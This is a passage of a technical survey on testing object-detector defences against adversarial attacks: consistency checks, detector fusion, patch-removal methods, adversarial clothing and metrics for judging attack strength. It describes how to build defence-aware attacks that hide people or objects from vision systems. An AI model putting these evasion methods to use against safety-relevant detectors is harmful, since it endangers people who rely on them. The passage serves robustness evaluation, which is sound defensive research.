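Suppose the evaluator runs the complete system on 1,000 clean images and sorts their alarm scores. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold goes just below the 50th-highest score. The attack then runs on 500 other images, with these results:

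| Result | Detections changed as intended | Detections not changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 300 | 25 |
| Alarm | 160 | 15 |

The attack fooled the detector on 460 of 500 images and also evaded the check on 300 of those, so its success rate is 60% (300 of 500). The fooling rate of 92% (460 of 500) doesn't account for the check, and the bypass rate of 65% (300 of 460) excludes attacks that failed to fool the detector. Counting every image without an alarm also gives 65% (325 of 500), but that includes 25 images on which the attack didn't fool the detector.

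The number of clean images limits the precision of the threshold. With 1,000 images, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 100, the uncertainty is about four percentage points either way.

The evaluator can also report mAP. If every attempt to attack an image failed or raised an alarm, the evaluator replaces that image with its clean original, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The mAP on the resulting set is a valid upper bound on robustness if the attacker must avoid alarms.

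A 5% false-alarm rate may be far too high in practice, since a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce 1.5 false alarms per second on average. Lowering the rate requires raising the alarm threshold, which makes evasion easier. In a test with 1,000 perturbed stop signs, SCEME detected 93% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 89% at 5%, 74% at 1% and 54% at 0.1%.

Those rates apply to single regions. If 5% of clean regions raised an alarm independently, 64% of clean images with 20 regions would raise at least one. Regions in the same image overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a 5% rate per region is still much less strict than a 5% rate per image. Yin and colleagues used the highest error in each image, which is the fairer basis for a whole-image alarm.

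AUC averages over every threshold, so it doesn't show how many attacked images pass at the one a system uses. If clean and attacked images have normally distributed alarm scores with equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 (the figure for the multi-task check under adaptive attack) means that about 25% of attacked images pass at a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 78% pass at 0.1%. The real distributions may differ, so an evaluator should report the detection rate at the threshold the system would use.

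### Which TOG goals a check catches

TOG's variants should differ in how conspicuous they are. The multi-task score makes the difference easy to calculate for a scene with ten objects that both models find. These values follow from the formula and are not measurements:

| Change | Score if only the detector is fooled | Score if both models are fooled identically |
|---|---|---|
| One object disappears | 0.95 | 1.00 |
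| One object changes its label | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All ten objects disappear | 0 | Undefined, as there are no boxes left |
| 200 false boxes appear | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Mass fabrication is the easiest attack to notice and the hardest to coordinate, because both models would have to output the same 200 boxes. Hiding or relabelling a single object barely changes the consistency score, even if the attack doesn't affect the second model. The average clean score in Chen and colleagues' adaptive test was 0.91, so a threshold low enough to accept most clean images would also accept a scene with one missing pedestrian. Checking each object would be stricter than averaging over the image. If neither model detects anything, the result depends on how the developer handles division by zero, and a program that treats two empty lists as consistent would let TOG's vanishing attack through.

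SCEME should detect a plausible relabelling less often than an absurd one, because a cat relabelled as a dog still suits its background, while a cat relabelled as an aeroplane does not. TOG's most-likely mislabelling attack should therefore trigger fewer alarms than its least-likely one, though neither paper on SCEME tests this. Yin and colleagues chose the false labels at random, and on VOC their static mislabelling attack evaded SCEME less often than their static attack that added one false object.

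With majority voting among three detectors, hiding an object takes less coordination than creating a false one. To create a false object, the attacker must make two detectors report the same class in nearly the same place. To hide a cow, the attacker only has to stop two detectors from agreeing with the third, so the cow disappears even if one calls it a horse and another calls it a dog. This is an inference from the voting rule, but it suggests testing a fused system with an untargeted attack as well as TOG's targeted ones.

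### Whether extra constraints make attacks more expensive

Yin and colleagues' results partly support the argument that a consistency check can limit an attacker even when it fails to stop the attack. On VOC, evading SCEME reduced the fooling rate for false objects from 90.5% to 68.2% but had no effect on the rate for hiding objects. When they allowed the perturbation only inside the target region, the rate for false objects fell further, to 34.5%. On COCO, complete success became less common as the number of objects in the image increased, probably because more objects had to be consistent with the false one.

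For fusion, Wu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument. They measure an ensemble's vulnerability by how far a small perturbation can move the average loss of its members. If the members' gradients have the same typical size $\sigma$ and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their result becomes

$$\text{vulnerability} \propto \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

If the detectors' gradients are independent ($\rho = 0$), vulnerability falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of detectors. Four such detectors would halve the effect of a given perturbation, so the attacker would need about twice the perturbation budget. Adding detectors doesn't help if they are identical ($\rho = 1$).

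That gain is modest compared with how easily TOG defeats a single detector. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the mislabelling attack still reduced SSD512 from 73.11 to 8.40 mAP when the budget was halved from 8/255 to 4/255. The formula also holds only for very small perturbations, and it concerns the average loss, whereas an attacker facing a majority vote can ignore the most resistant members. The closest direct test is Chen and colleagues' joint attack, which reduced two models with different backbones to below 0.4 mAP at the same time, although with a larger budget of 16/255.

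Fusion with another sensor is a stronger version of the defence, because changing the pixels of a camera image does not change the readings of a laser scanner (LiDAR). Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that detectors combining camera and LiDAR data usually resisted attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor networks did. But *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* reports that standard fusion methods can fail when an attacker perturbs one source, even if the other sources contain enough information for the right answer. The benefit depends on how the network combines its inputs and on the attacker being able to reach only one sensor.

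An evaluator can measure how much harder a constraint makes the attack by running the joint attack on the complete system at several budgets and an equally well-tuned attack on the detector alone. If the detector alone fails on half of the images at 2/255 and the complete system fails on half at 3/255, the defence has raised the required budget by 50%.

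## Attacking defences that find and remove patches

Most of the attacks so far change every pixel in the image slightly. A patch attacker can change only one small region, but may give its pixels any colour. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, write the attacked image as

$$x' = M \odot A(P) + (1-M) \odot x$$

where $P$ is the patch, $A$ scales it and moves it into position, and $M$ is 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. (This is a different group from the one that tested detector fusion.)

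A patch that hides objects has the same goal as TOG's vanishing attack, and one that makes the detector report nonexistent objects has the same goal as its fabrication attack. In the projection step, a patch attack clips each pixel value to the valid colour range instead of to within 8/255 of the original.

General filters do little against changes this large. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a patch called SysAdv hid stop signs in 72.8% of images without a defence and 75.1% with JPEG compression. But a region with unrestricted colours often looks unlike the rest of the scene, so patch-removal defences can search for it. These defences can fail by missing the patch or by removing the object the detector was supposed to find, and either failure is enough for an attacker who wants to hide a person.

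### What the defences look for

Some defences learn from examples what patches look like. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a segmentation network to mark patch pixels, extends the marked area to a complete patch shape and removes it. APM (Adversarial Pixel Masking) also learns its mask, using a network, MaskNet, placed in front of an existing detector. NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO detect patches the way a detector finds objects, by drawing boxes around them.

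Jedi uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are in a small window:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pixels with value $k$. The entropy is 0 for a window of one shade and 8 bits for a window that contains 256 shades equally often. Jedi treats high-entropy areas as parts of a patch, uses an autoencoder to complete the patch region, and fills it with weighted averages of the pixels around it. LGS (Local Gradients Smoothing) looks instead for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

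PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) needs no training on patches. It looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and react differently to image compression. It outlines them with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose segmentation network.

NutNet and DIFFender rely on generative models. NutNet splits the image into blocks and reconstructs them with an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce only clean images. It then covers the poorly reconstructed blocks with grey. DIFFender gives a diffusion model two text prompts, one to locate the patch and one to restore the image behind it.

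### Scores when the patch ignores the defence

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences under common conditions. The study used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then applied each patch to 1,000 images, which gave 94,000 attacked images of 416 × 416 pixels. Three of the 13 attacks are one method with different update rules, so the set is less varied than 13 separate methods would be.

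The table covers the nine defences that offer no proof of robustness. It gives AP50 for the person class, averaged over the detectors. The last column shows each defence's lowest score in the benchmark's main comparison, which leaves out some hiding patches. Some defences scored even lower against patches that Zheng and colleagues tested separately.

| Defence | Clean images | Hiding patches, mean | Hiding patches, lowest |
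|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

Zmask masks pixels that cause unusually strong activations inside the network. For the LGS and DIFFender rows, Zheng and colleagues did not test the defences exactly as published. They replaced LGS's smoothing with the same filling method as the other defences, and had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because its public code was incomplete.

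Zheng and colleagues optimised each patch on an undefended detector, so their test is white-box and worst-case, as they describe it, only for the detectors. For the defences, the attacks are static. Each patch also had to work on all 1,000 images. It is easier to make a patch that works on one image, just as TOG's per-image attacks did far more damage than its universal perturbation. The scores are therefore upper bounds on robustness, because adapting the patches to the defence or to a single image could lower them.

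The benchmark also shows why an evaluator should measure how well the detector finds objects, not how accurately the defence locates patches. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose localisation was only average. A defence can miss the edges of a patch and still disrupt the attack, or find the whole patch but also cover part of the person.

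Some defences fail against static patches that differ from their training examples. SAC scored only 4.17 AP50 against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch outside the main comparison. Zheng and colleagues then retrained SAC on their own, more varied collection, which did not include AdvCloak, and the score rose to 71.29. This improvement against an unfamiliar patch does not show that the retrained SAC would resist a patch designed to evade it.

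Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence on shape and texture. They report attack success, which counts objects that the detector misses, mislabels or locates badly. Lower values are better for the defender:

| Target and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 52.1% | 72.8% | 65.5% |
| Stop sign, smooth version of SysAdv | 37.5% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 48.3% |
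| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 58.7% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 29.8% | 12.4% | 33.2% |

SAC stopped most attacks with a square patch but few with a rectangular one. On stop signs, its results match the undefended detector's exactly, which suggests that it found no patches. An evaluator who sees identical figures should check how often the defence removed anything before judging it.

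### Writing the attack for the complete system

A removal defence computes a mask $\hat{m}$, which is 1 where it believes there is a patch, and passes this image to the detector:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\hat{m}) \odot x' + \hat{m} \odot c$$

Here $c$ is the filling, such as black or grey. The gradient of the loss at pixel $j$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_j} = (1-\hat{m}_j)\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}_j} + \sum_k (c_k - x'_k)\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}_k}\frac{\partial \hat{m}_k}{\partial x'_j}$$

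The first part describes how the pixel affects the detector directly, and the second how it affects the mask. If the defence finds the whole patch, $\hat{m}$ is 1 there and the first part is zero. If the mask comes from a hard threshold, the second part is zero too. The attack then receives no gradient and leaves the patch unchanged, even if a slightly different patch would have escaped detection.

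An attacker can get a usable gradient by replacing the segmentation network's yes-or-no mask with its probabilities when computing the gradient, which is a form of BPDA. At a patch probability of 0.9, for example, the probability's slope with respect to the network's raw score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is small but usable. The attacker can also add the probabilities on the patch to the loss as a penalty, as with the alarm scores of consistency checks.

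The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes how the benchmark's defence-aware attacks worked:

| Defences | How the attack took account of them |
|---|---|
| SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender, NutNet | Repeated the adaptive attack from the defence's own paper |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | Added the output of the patch-finding model to the loss |
| LGS | Added a term that favours smooth patches |
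| PAD | Required the patch to match its surroundings in meaning and appearance |

Zheng and colleagues plot AP before and after adaptation, but describe the results in the text without numbers. SAC was easy to bypass. NutNet, which had the best static scores, was more vulnerable than DIFFender. LGS was easier to evade than Jedi and Zmask, while PAD remained largely unaffected.

Five of these attacks came from the developers of the defences they target. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers' adaptive attacks on their own classifier defences are often too weak, so the successful attacks in this group are stronger evidence than the failed ones. DIFFender's resistance also has limited practical value, because one static patch had already reduced a DIFFender-protected detector to 11.98 AP50. Zheng and colleagues attribute this resistance to the randomness of the diffusion model, which an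 attacker would normally counter with EOT.

For Jedi and Zmask, they argue instead that a patch needs high entropy or strong activations to work, so an attacker who suppresses these also weakens the patch. Wu and colleagues' smooth patch gives this some support. Jedi and LGS both did worse against it than no defence, but it was a much weaker patch to begin with, and the ordinary SysAdv patch still succeeded more often against both defences. Two patches are too few to show that this trade-off is unavoidable. An attacker could try many degrees of smoothness and keep whichever does best against the complete system.

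### Does PAD resist attacks, or only gradients?

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to the complexity of SAM and its reliance on semantic differences, which make it hard to optimise a patch with gradients. If that is the main reason, the result comes from gradient masking, and a better attack could overturn it.

SAM is an ordinary neural network, so it has a gradient. The gradient more likely breaks in the steps around SAM, such as compressing the image, computing how much information two regions share, and deciding which outlined regions to remove. The supplement calls SAM's gradients "non-traceable", and the attack on PAD did not use them. Instead, the attack made the patch blend in, on the assumption that a well-matched patch would escape PAD. The optimisation did not include a test of whether PAD still flagged the patch.

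The result could mean that PAD found the blended patches, which would be evidence of robustness, or that the requirement to blend in made the patches too weak to hide anyone. The second explanation is plausible because naturalistic patches elsewhere in the benchmark were weaker than the conventional AdvPatch. Two types that look like dogs left undefended detectors at 73.48 and 71.23 AP50, while AdvPatch left them at 33.89.

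Running the blended patch on the same detector without PAD, as a control, would distinguish between the two readings. If the detector scored 75 without PAD and 78 with it, the patch would be weak and the test would provide little evidence about PAD. If it scored 35 without PAD and 78 with it, PAD would have stopped a strong patch that was designed to blend in.

Even that would not rule out gradient masking, because the attack made no use of PAD's decisions. A surrogate attack would use them. The evaluator runs PAD on several thousand images, trains a small network to predict its masks, and optimises patches through that network and the detector together. Zheng and colleagues report that PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so labelling 5,000 images would take around 42 hours on one machine. The training images must include patches that PAD misses as well as ones it finds, or the surrogate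 cannot learn to tell them apart. The evaluator then tests the finished patches on the real PAD. If many succeed, PAD's apparent robustness came from its missing gradient. If they fail, the evaluator has to check that the surrogate predicts PAD's masks correctly on those patches.

A gradient-free attack does not need the copy. It changes the patch, runs PAD and the detector, and keeps the change if the confidence score for the person falls. With 1,000 queries for each of 20 images, this would take about a week on one machine, or less on several. Optimising a separate patch for each image is easier than finding one universal patch. The search should start from the best static patch and from a blended one, because 1,000 queries from a random start may not be enough to find a patch that works even without PAD.

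Replacing SAM with a smaller segmentation network whose gradient is easier to use would test the explanation more directly. The replacement first has to match SAM's results against static patches. If a gradient attack then defeats the modified PAD, the same patches should be tested on the original. Success would show that SAM had made a weakness hard for gradient attacks to find, while failure would suggest that its outlines provide real protection.

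None of these tests appears in the benchmark or its supplement. But there is already evidence that PAD can fail even without an adaptive attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on five datasets with patches made on YOLOv2. The attack's average success rate across the datasets was 43.8% without PAD and 44.5% with it. PAD reduced the success rate on three datasets, by at most 6.4 percentage points, and increased it on the other two, by up to 12.3. On high-resolution images, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it. It also mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

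The paper says PAD does better on the INRIA pedestrian dataset because PAD was trained on it. But Zheng and colleagues describe PAD as needing no training, so object size, which the paper also mentions, is the more likely reason. Their benchmark used small images with a patch on every labelled person.

Zheng and colleagues found another weakness in PAD when they photographed printed patches. PAD tended to classify people as patches and remove them, so several defences that had scored lower than PAD on digital images now did better. This suggests that an adaptive attack could aim to make PAD cover the person. Optimising only to keep the patch out of PAD's mask would miss this failure. A loss based on whether the complete system still detects the person covers both goals.

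PAD's good scores in static tests are sound evidence that it removes many existing patches from images like those in the benchmark. It has not been shown to resist defence-aware attacks, and it takes 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

### Defences that do not search for the patch

Adversarial training does not require locating a patch. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use it to defend against both patches and printed textures, which can cover most of an object. Their group includes two of the researchers who broke RobustDet.

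Training on large, unrestricted patches would seem the obvious method, but it worked badly. Doubling the patch size in training made the detector much less robust, possibly because such patches destroy too much of the object. PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training) therefore combines two kinds of change:

1. It places a square patch at a random position inside each object's box, so that the detector can't use the patch to work out where the box is.
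2. It divides the square into smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest average gradients, where changes should do most harm.
3. It adds a faint perturbation of at most 4/255 across the whole image.
4. It updates the patch, the perturbation and the detector's weights from the same gradient calculation, using FreeAT and an adversarially trained backbone.

PBCAT's developers tested a Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT against two attacks that cover clothing with a texture. It scored 60.2 AP on people under AdvTexture, 29.7 points more than the best earlier defence, and 56.4 under AdvCaT, which restricts the texture to camouflage patterns. The training included neither kind of texture. These results are more credible than a high score from a patch remover, because the developers describe their attacks as adaptive and the defence has no mask or random step to block a gradient. But the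 developers were testing their own defence, so an evaluator should repeat the tests with other losses, more steps and larger textures.

AdROD relies on randomness instead. A generator network turns random numbers into small changes to the weights of a YOLO detector, so the system can use a new set of ten detectors for each frame. The system also uses these numbers to shuffle pixels within 4 × 4 blocks of the image before passing it to each detector. A patch rarely hides an object from all ten detectors, so the system looks for disagreement between their detections. It then combines these detections with those of the original detector.

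This continuous mode, AdROD-I, reduced SysAdv's success on stop signs from 72.8% to 19.5%, but it takes about 13 times as long as the original detector. A second mode, AdROD-II, turns on the extra detectors only after a tracked object suddenly disappears. In an outdoor test by the developers, a printed patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. On recordings from a third-party vehicle challenge, the stronger of two patches succeeded in 31.0% of frames against AdROD-I, 34.5% against AdROD-II and 75.9% without a defence. All these attacks were static.

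Wu and colleagues then ran two defence-aware attacks on AdROD-I. The attacker knew the design and the distribution of the random numbers, but not the numbers drawn. The first attack averaged the hiding loss over the original detector and either two or ten generated ones:

| What the attacker knows | Success with two generated detectors | Success with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector only (static attack) | 19.5% | 19.5% |
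| Also some previously generated weights | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Also the generator, but no previous weights | 25.7% | 15.3% |
| All of these | 24.5% | 16.9% |

The static attack used no generated detectors, so its figure is the same in both columns. The second attack was also designed to make the generated detectors agree, so that AdROD-I would not flag the hidden sign. It had a lower success rate than the first attack's 25.7% at every weight tested.

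Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD remains robust to both attacks, but the right-hand column shows that the attacks were not fully optimised. With ten generated detectors, all three informed attackers did worse than the one who ignored the defence, although they could have matched that attacker by using the static patch. Their patches' success against the original detector also fell, from 72.8% to between 22% and 33%. Wu and colleagues explain that one patch has to fool more models at once. This is harder, but AdROD-I itself runs ten detectors, so the attack with ten should match it better.

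The 25.7% success rate is therefore a minimum for an informed attacker. A stronger test would start from the static patch, run for longer, and concentrate the loss on the detectors that still detect the sign. The average loss can improve while one detector still detects the sign with high confidence, and AdROD-I is designed to recover such detections. If success stayed near 25% after these changes, the robustness claim would be much stronger. It would still apply only to hiding attacks, because AdROD does not address patches that create false objects.

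### One set of clothes against nine defences

Patch size can also make a defence look better than it is. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested FNC (Feature Norm Clipping), which limits unusually large features inside the detector. With a patch of the usual size, Faster R-CNN scored 37.30 AP without a defence and at least 53.01 with FNC, even when the attack was designed for FNC. They then made the patch's sides up to 1.5 times as long. The detector with FNC still scored above 60 against patches that weren't designed for FNC, but it did no better than the undefended detector against patches that were.

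The usual patch has sides one fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's box. On a box of 100 × 300 pixels, that patch covers about 13% of the area, and the largest patch in the experiment covers 30%. A static test would have missed the failure at every patch size, and so would an adaptive test at the usual size.

Clothing can cover much more of a person than a patch. Zhang and colleagues optimised one texture jointly on three versions of Faster R-CNN: the undefended detector, one with adversarial training and one with FNC. They then tested printed clothes with two wearers. An attack succeeded if the detector reported no correctly placed person with a confidence above 0.5. The table compares this joint texture with one optimised on the undefended detector alone:

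| Defence | Printed, undefended detector only | Printed, joint texture | Digital AP, joint texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training (4/255) | 5.5% | 64.8% | 11.08 |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% | 3.71 |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% | 1.19 |
| IDBD (entropy and pixel gradients) | 25.0% | 69.5% | 0.76 |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.60 |
| APE (feature filtering) | 92.2% | 94.5% | 0.36 |
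| UDF (a trained frame around the image) | 72.7% | 81.3% | 1.65 |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% | 17.24 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.60 |

The joint texture succeeded in at least 64.8% of images against each of the nine defences. It was optimised against only two of them, so it was a transfer attack against the other seven. An attack designed for one of those seven could succeed more often, so their figures are not worst cases. The nine did not include PAD, PBCAT or AdROD.

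Adversarial training shows most clearly why the static test is insufficient. The first texture succeeded in only 5.5% of images, but a texture optimised on the adversarially trained detector itself succeeded in 76.6%. The training used faint perturbations across the whole image, so this result doesn't show how PBCAT, which also trains on patches, would perform. PBCAT's scores against AdvTexture and AdvCaT aren't directly comparable with these figures either, because Zhang and colleagues used a different texture attack.

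SAC and NAPGuard again have exactly the same success rates as the undefended detector. SAC also harms detection when there is no attack. In a digital control with harmless random textures, the undefended detector scored 88.52 AP, but SAC reduced the score to 48.46. An evaluator who tested SAC only on adversarial clothing could therefore have blamed the attack for damage caused by SAC.

Digital tests did not reliably predict which defences would do best with printed clothes. Jedi had the highest digital AP against the joint texture, but in the physical test the attack succeeded less often against four other defences. Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's digital score to unrealistic rendering. A defence that looks for unusual pixel statistics can respond to traces of the simulation, so a digital evaluation should include harmless patches or textures inserted by the same software. If the defence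 removes those just as often, it may be detecting the software's traces rather than the attack.

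## Checking that the attack was strong enough and reporting the result

The score that a defended detector keeps under attack is only an upper bound on its robustness. It can be far too high because of a sign error in the code, an unsuitable step size or a missing gradient. No test can prove that a stronger attack doesn't exist, but Carlini and colleagues recommend many checks that expose weak ones. Five of them suit detectors well:

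| Check | Healthy result | Failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget step by step | mAP falls to about zero | mAP levels off well above zero, or rises | Step size too small for the budget, or a masked gradient |
| Double the steps and add random starts | mAP hardly changes | mAP keeps falling | The attack stopped too early |
| Try images made on other models | They do less harm than the white-box attack | They do more harm | A fault in the gradient through the defence |
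| Search without gradients | It finds almost nothing that the gradient attack missed | It succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed | A masked gradient or an unsuitable loss |
| Add random noise of the same size | mAP barely drops | Noise does about as much harm as the attack | A zero gradient or a sign error |

With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. No detector can find objects in that, so mAP must be close to zero at that budget. If mAP levels off before it gets close to zero, the evaluator should first check the attack's settings. For example, twenty steps of 2/255 from the clean image can change a pixel value by at most 40/255, so a budget of 64/255 makes this attack no stronger than a budget of 40/255. Choi and Tian's results for undefended YOLOv4 would have failed this check, because doubling the budget from 4/255 to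 8/255 lowered mAP only from 28.43 to 24.27.

Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on classifiers with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, and they suggest at least ten random starts. A result that levels off as steps are added doesn't prove the attack was strong enough. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off at a poor solution. RobustDet, for example, kept its score as the number of steps rose, but its score collapsed when the step size fell.

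Croce and Hein's remedy is Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. APGD needs only a loss and its gradient, so it works with any of the detector losses.

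One check on an attack's strength is whether images made on the model itself lower its mAP more than images transferred from other models, as they normally do. On YOLOv3-Darknet, Chow and colleagues measured 0.56 mAP for untargeted TOG images made on the model itself, and between 56 and 79 for images made on four other detectors. A badly chosen substitute model makes the check too easy to pass. Faster R-CNN kept 59.1 mAP on images made on YOLOv3-MobileNet, but 35.98 on images made on SSD512. Carlini and colleagues advise starting with the undefended version of the same model as the substitute and also trying an adversarially trained one.

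Square Attack is a gradient-free attack that needs only the model's output scores. It changes random square blocks of the image and keeps a change if it improves the loss. Croce and Hein ran it on a classifier defended with k-Winners-Take-All, a method by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The classifier scored 79.28% on clean images, 32.34% under the best gradient attack and 20.44% under Square Attack. Even the Square Attack result was far too high, since Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the defence's adversarially trained version to 0.16% with an attack written for it.

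The check is less useful for randomised defences, because random changes in the output hide small improvements in the attack. On one randomised classifier, Square left 78.61% accuracy while a gradient attack left 48.81%, even though Croce and Hein averaged 20 runs before accepting each change. The evaluator can run the search with the defence's random numbers fixed at one draw.

Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 noise samples per image. That takes about two and a half minutes per image, or four hours for 100 images, at the detection speed Chow and colleagues measured for YOLOv3-MobileNet. But one noisy copy of the whole test set is enough to catch a zero gradient or a sign error.

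The evaluator should make these comparisons on each image as well as on average. A white-box attack can reduce mAP more than a transferred perturbation and still fail on images where the transferred one succeeds. Those images often show what is wrong with the white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence can probably pass every check on their list, so the checks do not replace an attack designed for the defence.

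### Why AutoAttack cannot simply run on a detector

For image classifiers, AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of APGD with different losses, the third (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is Square. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from published defences and measured lower robustness than the developers had for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

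Li and colleagues, who broke RobustDet, decided against using AutoAttack on detectors because it was slow and some of its parts apply only to classification. One APGD loss compares the scores in a single list of classes, but a detector has such a list for each of thousands of candidate boxes. FAB needs a boundary between two labels, but a detector outputs a list of boxes, which has no single label. The rule for counting successes also applies only to classification, because an attack on a detector may hide two objects in an image and leave three.

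Speed would remain a problem even with these parts rewritten. An image that resists every attack needs 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, which would take nearly two and a half minutes at YOLOv3-MobileNet's measured speeds. If every image in a VOC test set resisted, the full run would take more than eight days.

An evaluator can still use APGD, Square's random search, the principle of combining dissimilar attacks, and Croce and Hein's comparison of losses. In that comparison, one classifier kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with the usual loss, but only 41.16% with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Its raw scores were so large that the gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel. A YOLO detector can have the same fault. If its raw objectness score for a dog is 20, the slope of the loss on the right answer is about 0.000000002, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero when it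 subtracts the objectness probability from 1. Counting the exact zeros in the gradient reveals the problem, and computing the loss directly from the raw scores avoids it.

### Combining several attacks

For a classifier, the evaluator can keep the worst result for each image and then average:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\;\min_{a}\; \text{correct}\big(a(x)\big)$$

Here $a$ runs over the attacks, and "correct" is 1 if the classifier still gives the right label and 0 otherwise. This figure is never higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. On Xiao and colleagues' classifier, it was 18.50%, compared with 20.44% under Square alone.

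AP is calculated by ranking the boxes from the whole dataset together, so choosing the attack that gives the lowest AP on each image may not give the lowest AP for the dataset. Suppose three images contain one dog each, and two attacks affect only the first image. The detector finds the dogs in the other two images with scores of 0.80 and 0.70.

| Attack on the first image | Its boxes | AP50, first image alone | AP50, all three images |
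|---|---|---|---|
| A | True 0.95, false 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| B | False 0.20, true 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Attack B looks stronger on the first image, but attack A lowers AP more over the whole dataset because its confident false box outranks the true boxes in the other two images. The upper bound therefore has to be the lowest AP among the separate attacks and their combination.

Li and colleagues' results for CWAT, a training method that balances common and rare classes, show how much measured robustness can depend on the loss the attack uses. The SSD model trained with CWAT kept 21.0 AP50 when the attack raised the class loss, 38.5 with the box loss and 20.4 with the class-weighted sum of both. Its robustness is therefore at most 20.4 AP50, since an attacker is free to use the strongest attack. Reporting only the box-loss attack would have nearly doubled the apparent robustness, and the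 average of the three, 26.6, would also be too high.

Selective reporting can also reverse a comparison. Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone scored 32.2 under its worst attack. Someone who compared that figure with CWAT's 38.5 would conclude that the SSD model was more robust, but that model's worst result is almost 12 points lower.

### Matching the metric to the goal

A low mAP doesn't show which kind of error an attack caused. On YOLOv3-Darknet, Chow and colleagues measured 0.32 mAP for TOG's vanishing attack, which removes boxes, and 0.25 for its fabrication attack, which adds them.

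The clearest measure of a vanishing attack is its success rate, the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack. An object that keeps its box but gets a wrong label doesn't count as a success, so the rate measures hiding separately from mislabelling.

Fabrication attacks should be measured by the false positives they create. Chow and colleagues count an attack as successful on an image if the number of boxes rises, so one that removes three real boxes and adds two false ones counts as a failure. The false-positive rate, the share of all predicted boxes that are false, avoids this problem, but it can rise without any new false boxes. If a detector reports eight true boxes and two false ones, the rate is 20%, and hiding six of the true boxes raises it to 50%. The evaluator should therefore also report the number of false boxes per image, at the confidence threshold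 the system would use.

Winter and colleagues add two scores that help to separate location errors from label errors. APloc is AP with all classes merged into one, so a dog labelled as a cat still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) takes the most confident box that overlaps each real object well enough and checks its label:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{real objects found with the right label}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

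These are the measured losses on YOLOv3, as percentages of the clean score. EBAD and OSFD used YOLOv3 as the source model, and CAA used it together with Faster R-CNN.

| Attack and its goal | Loss in mAP | Loss in APloc | Loss in CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, mislabelling | 74.5 | 19.5 | 51.0 |
| CAA, mislabelling with context | 92.1 | 52.1 | 67.8 |
| OSFD, any error | 91.3 | 93.5 | 70.2 |
| PhantomSponges, fabrication | 16.0 | 10.1 | 11.4 |

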